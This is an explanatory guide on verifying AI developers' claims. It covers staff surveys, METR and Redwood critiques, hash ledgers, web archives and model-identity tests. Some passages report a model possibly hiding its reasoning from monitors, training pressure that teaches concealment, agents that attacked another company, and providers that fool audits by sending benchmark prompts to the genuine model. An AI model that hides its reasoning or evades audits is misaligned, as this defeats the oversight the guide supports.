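Anthropic did not say that the productivity figure came from the 18 staff whose survey the card describes a few pages earlier, so the number of respondents may not have been 18. The earlier survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

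The missing range matters because very different sets of answers can have the same geometric mean. For four answers, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. It is 4 if four people each answer "4×", but also if they answer 1×, 1×, 16× and 16×, although half of them gained nothing. The first set of answers would suggest that the model helps with most kinds of work, and the second that it helps greatly with a few jobs and not at all with the rest.

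Anthropic's main reason for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold was a judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the survey. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to others. The examples it published of the model's mistakes help, but an outsider can't tell how typical they are.

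### What "four times more productive" could mean

The most detailed criticism of the figure came from an AI safety research organization. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out four meanings of "productivity uplift":

- Having AI is as useful to the company as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
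- Having AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees. This is worth much less, because extra people can't always speed up work that has to happen in sequence.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI now does some large share of the work, such as writing most of the code.

The extra time that the same work would take without AI can easily overstate how much the company gained from using it. Suppose an engineer asks a model for twenty charts. Repeating her week without AI would take far longer if she had to draw them all by hand, but she would have skipped most of them, so the company gained much less than that extra time suggests.

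Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were effectively working four times as fast. The post's author guessed about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Outsiders can't check that impression either. But the author also published a simple model of how faster staff would affect AI progress, and outsiders can check the arithmetic:

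**research speed-up = (staff speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45**

If computing power stays the same, staff who work four times as fast make research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff would not speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, which is not far below a doubling. With Redwood's guess of 1.55 for the staff speed-up, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

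The exponents are also uncertain. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff. Over that range, a true fourfold speed-up of staff would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, so progress could more than double.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40×, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood's central formula gives only about 5.3×. The same formula gives 40× only if the exponent for staff is about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value Redwood finds plausible. Anthropic may have used a different formula, or it may have meant something looser by "uplift". The card doesn't include enough detail for a reader to tell, and Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its model or have a third party review it.

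There are other reasons to be cautious about staff estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. This survey measured the value of work rather than speed, so the two surveys are not directly comparable. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind.

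Anthropic later published more about the productivity survey, and how it interpreted the answers, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Redwood's author added a note welcoming this. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi also discusses an extended survey in the same card that was about Mythos rather than Opus 4.7. Anyone checking the original sentence now should therefore read both cards, because the later one may supply a part that was missing in April. METR's November 2026 assessment, covered in a later section, also examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

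### How many published claims outsiders can check

Gaps like these appear to be common. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. It asked whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information published with it, and scored the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21 per cent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the company had not fully described how it ran the test, or outsiders lacked access to the context needed to evaluate the claim.

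Companies could fix ambiguous wording with little effort by writing more carefully. They could often publish fuller test descriptions too, though some details might help people misuse a model or game the test. Lack of access is harder to fix, because readers can't run a private test on an unreleased model, however clearly the claim is written.

The 21 per cent figure depends on both the sample and the rubric. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 13 to 33 per cent, and the range is wider still because claims from the same document tend to have the same faults. Chaudhury also designed the rubric for this study. More claims would pass a more lenient one, and a claim that fails this one may still be true.

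Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit, rated 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany models) on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule judged 38.1 per cent of the claims well supported and 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3 per cent were well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. The two audits don't contradict each other, because "well supported" and "directly verifiable" are different standards and were applied to different documents. Both audits found that most claims fell short, and Mahule's results suggest that the problem is worse for safety claims.

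### When the evidence doesn't support the conclusion

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined each step of the argument and concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

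Anthropic's models had already passed most of the company's automatic tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic argued that the survey showed Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to the software around it, and so could not fully automate AI research. It also argued that AI research would probably give early warning of automation in other fields, so the risk was low in every field.

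The lowest answer staff could choose on the survey's crucial question was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded a reassuring, unanimous "unlikely". Staff also read on the form that the company would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards low estimates.

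Five respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, when a company follows up only on worrying answers, the overall result is likely to become less worrying.

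One of the five participants in an Anthropic survey never directly said whether the model met the threshold, yet Anthropic wrote that no participant believed it did. In the original version of its review, METR called this a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. Anthropic handled its later survey of 18 staff on Mythos Preview differently, publishing the answers without following them up and adding that it suspected a follow-up would lower them. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

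The later steps had gaps too. METR argued that a model could greatly accelerate AI progress without fully automating research, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in a field such as biology.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6, which had produced no credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Readers need to know both that METR agreed with Anthropic and that it found the evidence inadequate. Otherwise, they could overrate the survey or wrongly conclude that METR considered the model dangerous.

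In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot sabotage risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic described nine routes by which this might happen and made three general claims about the models' abilities and aims. METR rated each claim separately on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and how far METR agreed with it. It found the evidence, taken together, rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion.

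Because Anthropic had divided its argument into separate claims, METR could say where it disagreed. One claim was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex tasks". METR objected that Anthropic had not made clear how complex a task had to be, and suggested defining complexity by task length. The threshold mattered because a model might pursue a simple hidden aim without writing any reasoning about it. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident in its monitoring, but still considered the overall risk low.

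Anthropic also revised parts of the report after METR asked for missing detail. It had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of that reasoning. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Over successive drafts, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. METR still could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model.

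The 2025 report was better argued, but its case was also easier to make. Opus 4 was a weaker model, and METR cited the model's limited abilities as a reason to discount some of the remaining doubts. As models improve, evidence of the same quality will support less reassuring conclusions.

### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards are meant to get developers to supply these details without being asked. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in.

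STREAM asks a developer to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and scored the test, and which model version it used. The developer should describe how it tried to get the best performance from the model and whether safeguards were switched on. It should report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a human score for comparison or a reason for not having one. It should also explain how the results led to its conclusion and what results would have changed that conclusion.

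Staff surveys fall outside STREAM's scope, but critics of Anthropic's surveys have asked for similar details. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, a description of how long participants had used the model, and an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent" for people who think the risk is very low. Redwood Research wanted to know the exact question and how long people had spent on it, and asked Anthropic to say so if it didn't put much weight on the survey.

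A developer can fill in every field of such a template and still give false answers or leave out a test, which a later section discusses. But some fields are hard to fill in without committing to something. If Anthropic had said before its 16-person survey how many worrying answers would change its conclusion, readers could have compared that number with the five it initially received.

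## Authenticating documents, dates and records

Historians use external criticism to establish whether a document is authentic and unaltered. They use internal criticism to judge how far to believe it, which depends on whether the author was in a position to know the facts and had reason to be candid.

The best-known case of external criticism dates from 1440, when the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. In this decree, the fourth-century emperor Constantine supposedly gave the papacy authority over Rome and the western empire, and popes had relied on it for centuries. Valla pointed out that its Latin was wrong for the period. For example, it listed "satraps" among Rome's high officials, a title that Romans of Constantine's time did not give them. Historians now generally date the forgery to the eighth century. Valla worked for a king in conflict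 with the pope, so he had a motive for attacking the document, but anyone who knew Latin could check his evidence.

A system card on a developer's own website is nearly always authentic, so most of the doubt is about whether its claims are true. A leaked memo may be frank, but its authenticity is often the main doubt, and someone first has to show that its supposed author exists.

Internal criticism can justify trusting some of an author's statements more than others. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how Anthropic's model attacked flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. They were very confident that the attacks worked, because they had run the model's programs and gained full control of the machine. They were less sure of their explanation of how the attacks worked, and noted that they were not specialists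 in that part of Linux. A reader can reasonably trust their claim that the attacks worked more than their explanation.

### From a quoted claim to a dated original

Most people first see a developer's claim in a news article or a social media post. The first step in checking it is to trace it to the earliest version the developer published, because people drop the conditions attached to figures as they repeat them, and sometimes the figures change too. Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it sent journalists a draft announcement reporting that the model scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, but the published post gave the score as 99.99 per cent. A reporter who relied on the draft would have quoted a genuine OpenAI document but printed a different figure from the public post.

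The next step is to establish who produced the claim and when. "OpenAI" is too vague an author for internal criticism because different research teams at the company calculate different scores and pass them to a central team that publishes them. A spokesperson who explains a score is therefore usually repeating what someone else reported. The test and the report about it have separate dates, and the web page may still show its original publication date after staff have edited it.

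A digital signature can help authenticate a document. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Developers seldom sign system cards this way, but many organizations' mail servers automatically sign outgoing email. In 2016, outside experts used these signatures to authenticate some of the emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A valid signature shows that a message came through the organization's server unaltered, though the message may still be mistaken or dishonest.

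Metadata, the information a file carries about its own creation, is much weaker evidence because anyone can edit it. It is most useful for finding contradictions, like Valla's satraps. If an evaluation log claims to be from March but names a software version that came out in May, someone has some explaining to do. The explanation may be innocent, since copying or converting a file often resets its dates. With a log, it is also worth checking that the number of transcripts matches the number of attempts in the report and that their results add up to the published score. (Proving which model produced them is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

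### How a reporter found changes to OpenAI's figures

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save timestamped copies of public pages. Developers don't control these copies, so outsiders can use them to find unannounced changes. Forlini (2026) did this with OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The post was separate from the model's system card but included results on cybersecurity and on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

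OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The archive had saved it several times, which allowed Forlini to compare the figures:

| Figure in the post | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | Later on 3 September | 4 September, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
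| FrontierMath Tier 4 (difficult mathematics), Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| The same test, Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| The same test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's mathematics score stayed the same, but its lead over Anthropic's model went from 9.8 percentage points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. Some of OpenAI's changes went against its own interest, such as raising the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare test by between one and two points.

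The archived copies also show that OpenAI changed the reported hallucination rate from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent between 3:11 p.m., the time of the fifth copy, and 5:20 p.m., the time of the sixth. They can't show why. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. It said it withdrew the post for a reason unrelated to the scores, but declined to give that reason. It had earlier blamed a software bug and then an internet outage, and these changes in its account are a good reason not to rely heavily on any of the three explanations.

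A few percentage points is also a lot when the rate is only 4.2 per cent. If the hallucination test had 500 questions, two runs of the same model would differ by 2.2 points or more about one time in twenty. With 5,000 questions, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions, so readers can't tell which case applies.

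Deletions are easier to interpret than changing scores. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported in March that Anthropic had removed several commitments from its "Transparency Hub", a web page formerly called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". Anthropic had made the commitments in 2023 at the Biden administration's urging, including a promise to share information about managing AI risks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the deletion. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic appeared to have given no notice. The old text shows that Anthropic once published the promise, but the removal doesn't show that Anthropic stopped keeping it.

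Some groups now do this kind of comparison routinely. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard on which the group tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Automatic trackers catch more, but much of what they catch is trivial. One such tracker, ConductAtlas (2026), recorded a change to OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 system card on 27 August 2026. The page had gained a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Soon afterwards ConductAtlas found that the page for GPT-5.5 had lost its link to the same article. A link to newer safety material about Astra had replaced it, and both pages probably just list recent articles, though the removal could look like an attempt to hide the incident. ConductAtlas rated both changes as low in severity. The system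 card itself is often a separate PDF, so someone who compares only the web page would miss a change to the card.

It helps to check the developer's own record of changes before calling a change unannounced. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that Anthropic had released a model without meeting requirements it had previously promised to meet. The journalist later had to add a clarification. Anthropic's version-history page didn't explicitly highlight the change to one of its commitments, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. Anthropic can fairly be criticized for disclosing the change where few people would look, but that is different from concealing it.

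### Keeping track of a leaked file

A leaked file has no official page to compare it with, so its credibility depends heavily on who has handled it. The first person to receive it should keep the original untouched, work on a copy, and write down where the file came from, when it arrived and in what form. Each later holder should add an entry to this record. The record can stay private if publishing it would expose the source, but a reporter can tell readers how many people had the file before publication and whether any of them could have edited it.

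Anthropic's accidental leak of plans for Claude Mythos in March 2026 had a short chain of custody. Staff had left a draft blog post in a publicly accessible data store, where independent security researchers found it, according to *Leak reveals Anthropic's 'Mythos,' a powerful AI model* (2026). AI Productivity, a technology website, reported that someone notified the company on the evening of 26 March and that it closed the store by the next morning. After that, outsiders could no longer download the draft, and previously saved copies became the only public evidence. Anthropic acknowledged the exposure, and on 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, so there is little doubt that the leak was genuine.

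AI Productivity also reported that outsiders could retrieve deleted documents from the store by requesting old revisions. Even a genuine draft can mislead, because it may contain sentences that the company rejected as wrong. A leaked draft is therefore better evidence of what somebody at the company wrote than of what the company believed.

### How a hash commitment works

Archived copies and custody records help only once a document has left the company. A developer that wants to keep a result secret for now, but prove later that the result hasn't changed, can use a hash commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code.

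Call the result *m*, the hash function *H* and the code *c*. The developer:

1. writes down *m* exactly as it will later publish it;
2. generates a long random number *r* and keeps it secret;
3. computes **c = H(r, m)**;
4. publishes *c* somewhere that other people will keep a dated copy.

To open the commitment, the developer publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can then compute *H(r, m)* and compare it with *c*. If they match, the developer had that exact result by the time *c* was published.

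The random number *r* prevents others from finding *m* by guessing. Suppose *m* is a test score between 0.0 and 100.0 per cent, to one decimal place. There are only 1,001 possible scores, so if the developer published *H(m)* alone, a rival could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. If the hash also includes *r*, and *r* is 256 random bits, the rival would have to guess *r* too. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

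### Anthropic's commitments to undisclosed software flaws

Anthropic used this method when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, but more than 99 per cent of them had not yet been fixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore published at least 15 hashes of reports on some of the flaws and of programs that exploited them. The hashes covered flaws in web browsers, the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems and cryptography software, among other software.

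Anthropic didn't mention adding a random *r*. This probably matters little for a long technical report, since an outsider would have to guess every word of it. It would matter a great deal if Anthropic hashed a short statement the same way, such as the name of a program and the severity of its flaw.

The commitments were also weak evidence on the day Anthropic published them, because the hashed files "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. But the hashes made it possible to expose a false claim later. The team promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline would have been 20 August. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to reveal the details "after a fix is in place", which is looser because some flaws never get fixed.

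Anthropic later set up a public ledger of commitments, which listed 7,349 by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. It also shows the severity of the software flaw once Anthropic has reported it, and the software's name once the agreed period of secrecy ends.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check an opened entry by downloading the original data file, computing its hash and comparing it with the one in the ledger. The file has to follow strict formatting rules because a single extra space would change the hash. It includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time. If an outside security firm later changes its rating, readers can see both ratings, so nobody can quietly make an early prediction look better than it was.

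The date of an entry in Anthropic's hash ledger is less secure than the content. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. To date an entry independently, an outsider has to find the earliest copy of the ledger that includes the entry and was saved by someone other than Anthropic.

Anthropic revised the page to make a weaker and more accurate claim about the ledger. In a copy that another website stored on 23 May 2026, Anthropic stated that the ledger allowed a finding's existence and commitment date to "be proved" without revealing its content. By November, Anthropic had removed that wording and added the warning about dates.

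### Twenty commitments and one opened result

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, publishes a commitment to each result and later opens one, which is a pass. This proves that the developer had that result when it published the commitment and has not altered it since. But the other 19 could all be failures, so a pass that the developer picked from many results is weak evidence.

Readers can be misled if they don't know about the other commitments. If the developer scattered all 20 across obscure web pages and then pointed to one, the passed test looks like the only one it ran. If it posted them all in one place, readers can ask for the rest and distrust the pass until they get them.

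The same trick can fake a prediction. A developer that wanted to show how well it understood its models could make a separate commitment in March to each of the 1,001 possible scores on a future test. If the real score in June was 73.4 per cent, it could open the commitment to that score and never mention the other 1,000. The opened commitment would pass every mathematical check. The number of commitments therefore has to be public, along with a rule about what the developer must commit to.

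Anthropic's ledger meets the first condition, because anyone can see that it has 7,349 entries. Its rule for what to enter is looser. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while its models had produced 37,966 candidates by the same date. Many of those are presumably false alarms or duplicates, but outsiders can't count the real flaws that Anthropic has not entered. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example if the finding was wrong or staff edited the details and gave it a new hash. The old hash stays in the ledger, crossed out, but readers may never learn what it stood for. Outsiders should count the withdrawn entries and be suspicious if there are many.

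### Append-only public logs

A public count is only useful if the developer can't reduce it later by deleting entries. In an append-only log, the operator can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without being noticed. One way to build such a log is to include the previous code in each new one:

**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)**

Here *eₙ* is the newest entry, *hₙ₋₁* is the code for the log before that entry is added, and *hₙ* is the code for the log afterwards. If the operator deletes entry 7 of 20, every code from the seventh onwards changes, so anyone who saved the twentieth code will find that it no longer matches. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare the codes they have saved. From 1995, the company Surety solved this by printing a weekly code in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, because nobody could replace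 the copies held in every library.

The web already relies on logs of this kind. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested. These logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, which makes checking quick. In a log of 7,349 entries, about 13 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included.

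Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from its ledger. With each update, it publishes a revision number and a checksum (a hash of the whole data file). It doesn't describe any link between one revision's checksum and the next, so outsiders can catch a deletion only if they keep old copies and check that every hash in them is also in the newest copy. Totals can still fall for legitimate reasons. In the 2 November update, three of Anthropic's totals were lower than a month earlier, and Anthropic explained that many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini that he would like developers to explain revised benchmark scores in a similar way.

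A developer could keep the same kind of log for its safety tests. It would enter a commitment to the test plan before each run and another to the full transcripts afterwards. The transcripts could stay confidential, and an assessor who read them a year later could confirm that nobody had edited them since they were logged. If the developer had deleted them, the log would still contain the commitment, but the developer would have no transcripts that matched it.

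Major browsers enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates without proof that they are in a public log, so a company that wants a working website has to comply. AI developers currently lose nothing by not logging their tests. Regulators, large customers or benchmark organizers could change that by refusing results from tests that the developer hadn't logged before running them.

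## Confirming which model produced a result

A test log can be authentic, correctly dated and unaltered, and still come from a different model than the one people use. The company may have tested an earlier checkpoint, or a version tuned for the test. After launch, whoever runs the model may switch some customers to a cheaper version when demand is high. Before relying on the log, an outsider needs to know whether the model tested, the model described and the model served to the public are the same. Researchers at a workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* gave this question considerable attention, because outside evaluators' results may no longer hold once a company modifies the model.

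### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. The score put Meta's entry second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

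Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena and released a different one for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the downloadable version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social media post quoted in that article put it 32nd.

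Meta had reported a real score. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized entries, and Meta had entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the version it was giving away. (Companies can also test many variants privately and enter the best one, which the next section covers.)

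LMArena could settle the matter within days because Maverick's weights were public. If Meta had offered the model only through its own service, LMArena could have tested what the service supplied, but it could not have confirmed that ordinary customers were getting the same model.

Outsiders can check a model's identity by comparing samples of its text, by relying on a secure processor, or by asking for a cryptographic proof. Comparing text needs only public access, while the other two methods need the company's help.

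### Comparing samples of text

The company that runs a model is often not the one that developed it. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and they can save money by running a quantized copy, which stores each weight with less precision. The copy is usually almost as good as the original, but not identical to it.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed how a customer could detect such changes from the text of the replies alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, and collects several replies from each. Models generate text partly at random, so even two genuine copies rarely give identical replies. The customer therefore checks whether replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source.

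The test measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates a distance between the two sources:

**distance = average similarity within source A + average similarity within source B − 2 × average similarity between A and B**

Suppose two replies from the genuine copy match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match at 12, and one reply from each source match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the customer can pool all the replies, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If only eight of the 1,000 random splits give a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

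Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, of up to 50 tokens. The median detection rate for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A failed test is therefore about 15 times as likely with an altered model as with a genuine one. A pass is weaker evidence, because it is only about 4 times as likely with a genuine model as with an altered one.

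In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, one or two of 31 genuine services would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. The test can't identify the cause, which might be a copy that is cheaper to run, a hidden watermark or an incorrectly implemented setting.

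### How a provider can evade the test

A provider that wants to cheat can make the differences harder to find. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways of doing so, the simplest of which is to choose a substitute very similar to the original, such as a quantized copy. On smaller models, the same statistical test detected quantized copies less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually close to 5 per cent, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. Programs trained to recognize a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling a quantized copy from the original.

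Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much either. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly stated their size or quantization level less than 5 per cent of the time. Many of the checks also gave wrong results when the model had a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama.

A provider can also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. The distance in the formula is proportional to the square of the share substituted, so if the cheaper model produces a fifth of the replies, the distance falls to one twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution. Or the provider can recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, in which case an audit using those questions finds no substitution while ordinary customers still get the cheaper model.

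*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that works better against both tactics. The auditor sends each prompt to the service only once, which looks less like an audit, and generates about 100 replies to the same prompt with a genuine copy of the model. The auditor then ranks the service's reply among these using the copy's probabilities. If the service is running the genuine model, its replies should be equally likely to take any rank. In tests with a quantized copy of Google's Gemma 2, this method detected partial substitution more often than the alternatives.

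All of these tests need a genuine copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. They can still compare a service's replies over time. An external assessor who tests a model before launch could save a few hundred replies to ordinary prompts, then send the same prompts to the public service after launch. A clear difference would be a good reason to ask the company what it had changed. It would not prove that the company had swapped the model, because the public service may have different hidden instructions, filters or settings.

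An embedded assessor with access to the weights can run much stricter checks than ordinary customers of a closed model can. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts statistical tests with a check in which the provider and the assessor use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The assessor can then work out what the reply should have been, apart from small rounding differences. The provider can also supply short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. According to a summary published by MATS, a research training program, such fingerprints distinguished a heavily quantized copy from the original almost perfectly after two tokens.

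### Relying on a secure processor

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which program a secure processor is running. As the machine starts up, the processor hashes each piece of software and signs the hashes with a secret key that the chip's maker built into it. The outsider can check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones. This identifies a model only if the signed hashes include one for the model's weights and someone the outsider trusts confirms which weights have that hash.

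AI companies have been developing this technology mainly for their own security. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in June 2025 in which a server releases secret keys only to machines whose hashes match. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. The design would let Anthropic trust its own machines, but outsiders would also need to see the signed statements and know what the hashes stood for before they could trust Anthropic.

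Hardware attestation adds much less overhead to running a model than current cryptographic proofs do, and the model can keep using its normal arithmetic. But the outsider has to trust the chip's maker. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, this means relying on the maker's master keys, the software built into the chip, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its timing or power use. Song adds that the method works only on certain GPUs (the processors that run most AI models), not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

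NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used GPUs, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection its H100 chip offers. This may matter little to a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but it is more serious when the company under scrutiny keeps the chips in its own building and has as much time as it wants to attack them.

### How FlashProve works

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve produces a zk-SNARK, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the calculation's secret inputs, which in this case are the model's weights.

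The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. With the hash commitments described in the previous section, the developer eventually reveals the document, but FlashProve lets the developer keep the weights secret forever, because each later proof refers to the commitment without opening it. In Anthropic's tests, preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. Each commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the developer has to make another.

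The proof then applies to an integer version of the model, which calculates only with whole numbers. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that the order varies with the software and with how many requests the GPU is handling at once. A tiny difference can make the model choose another word, and every later word may then change.

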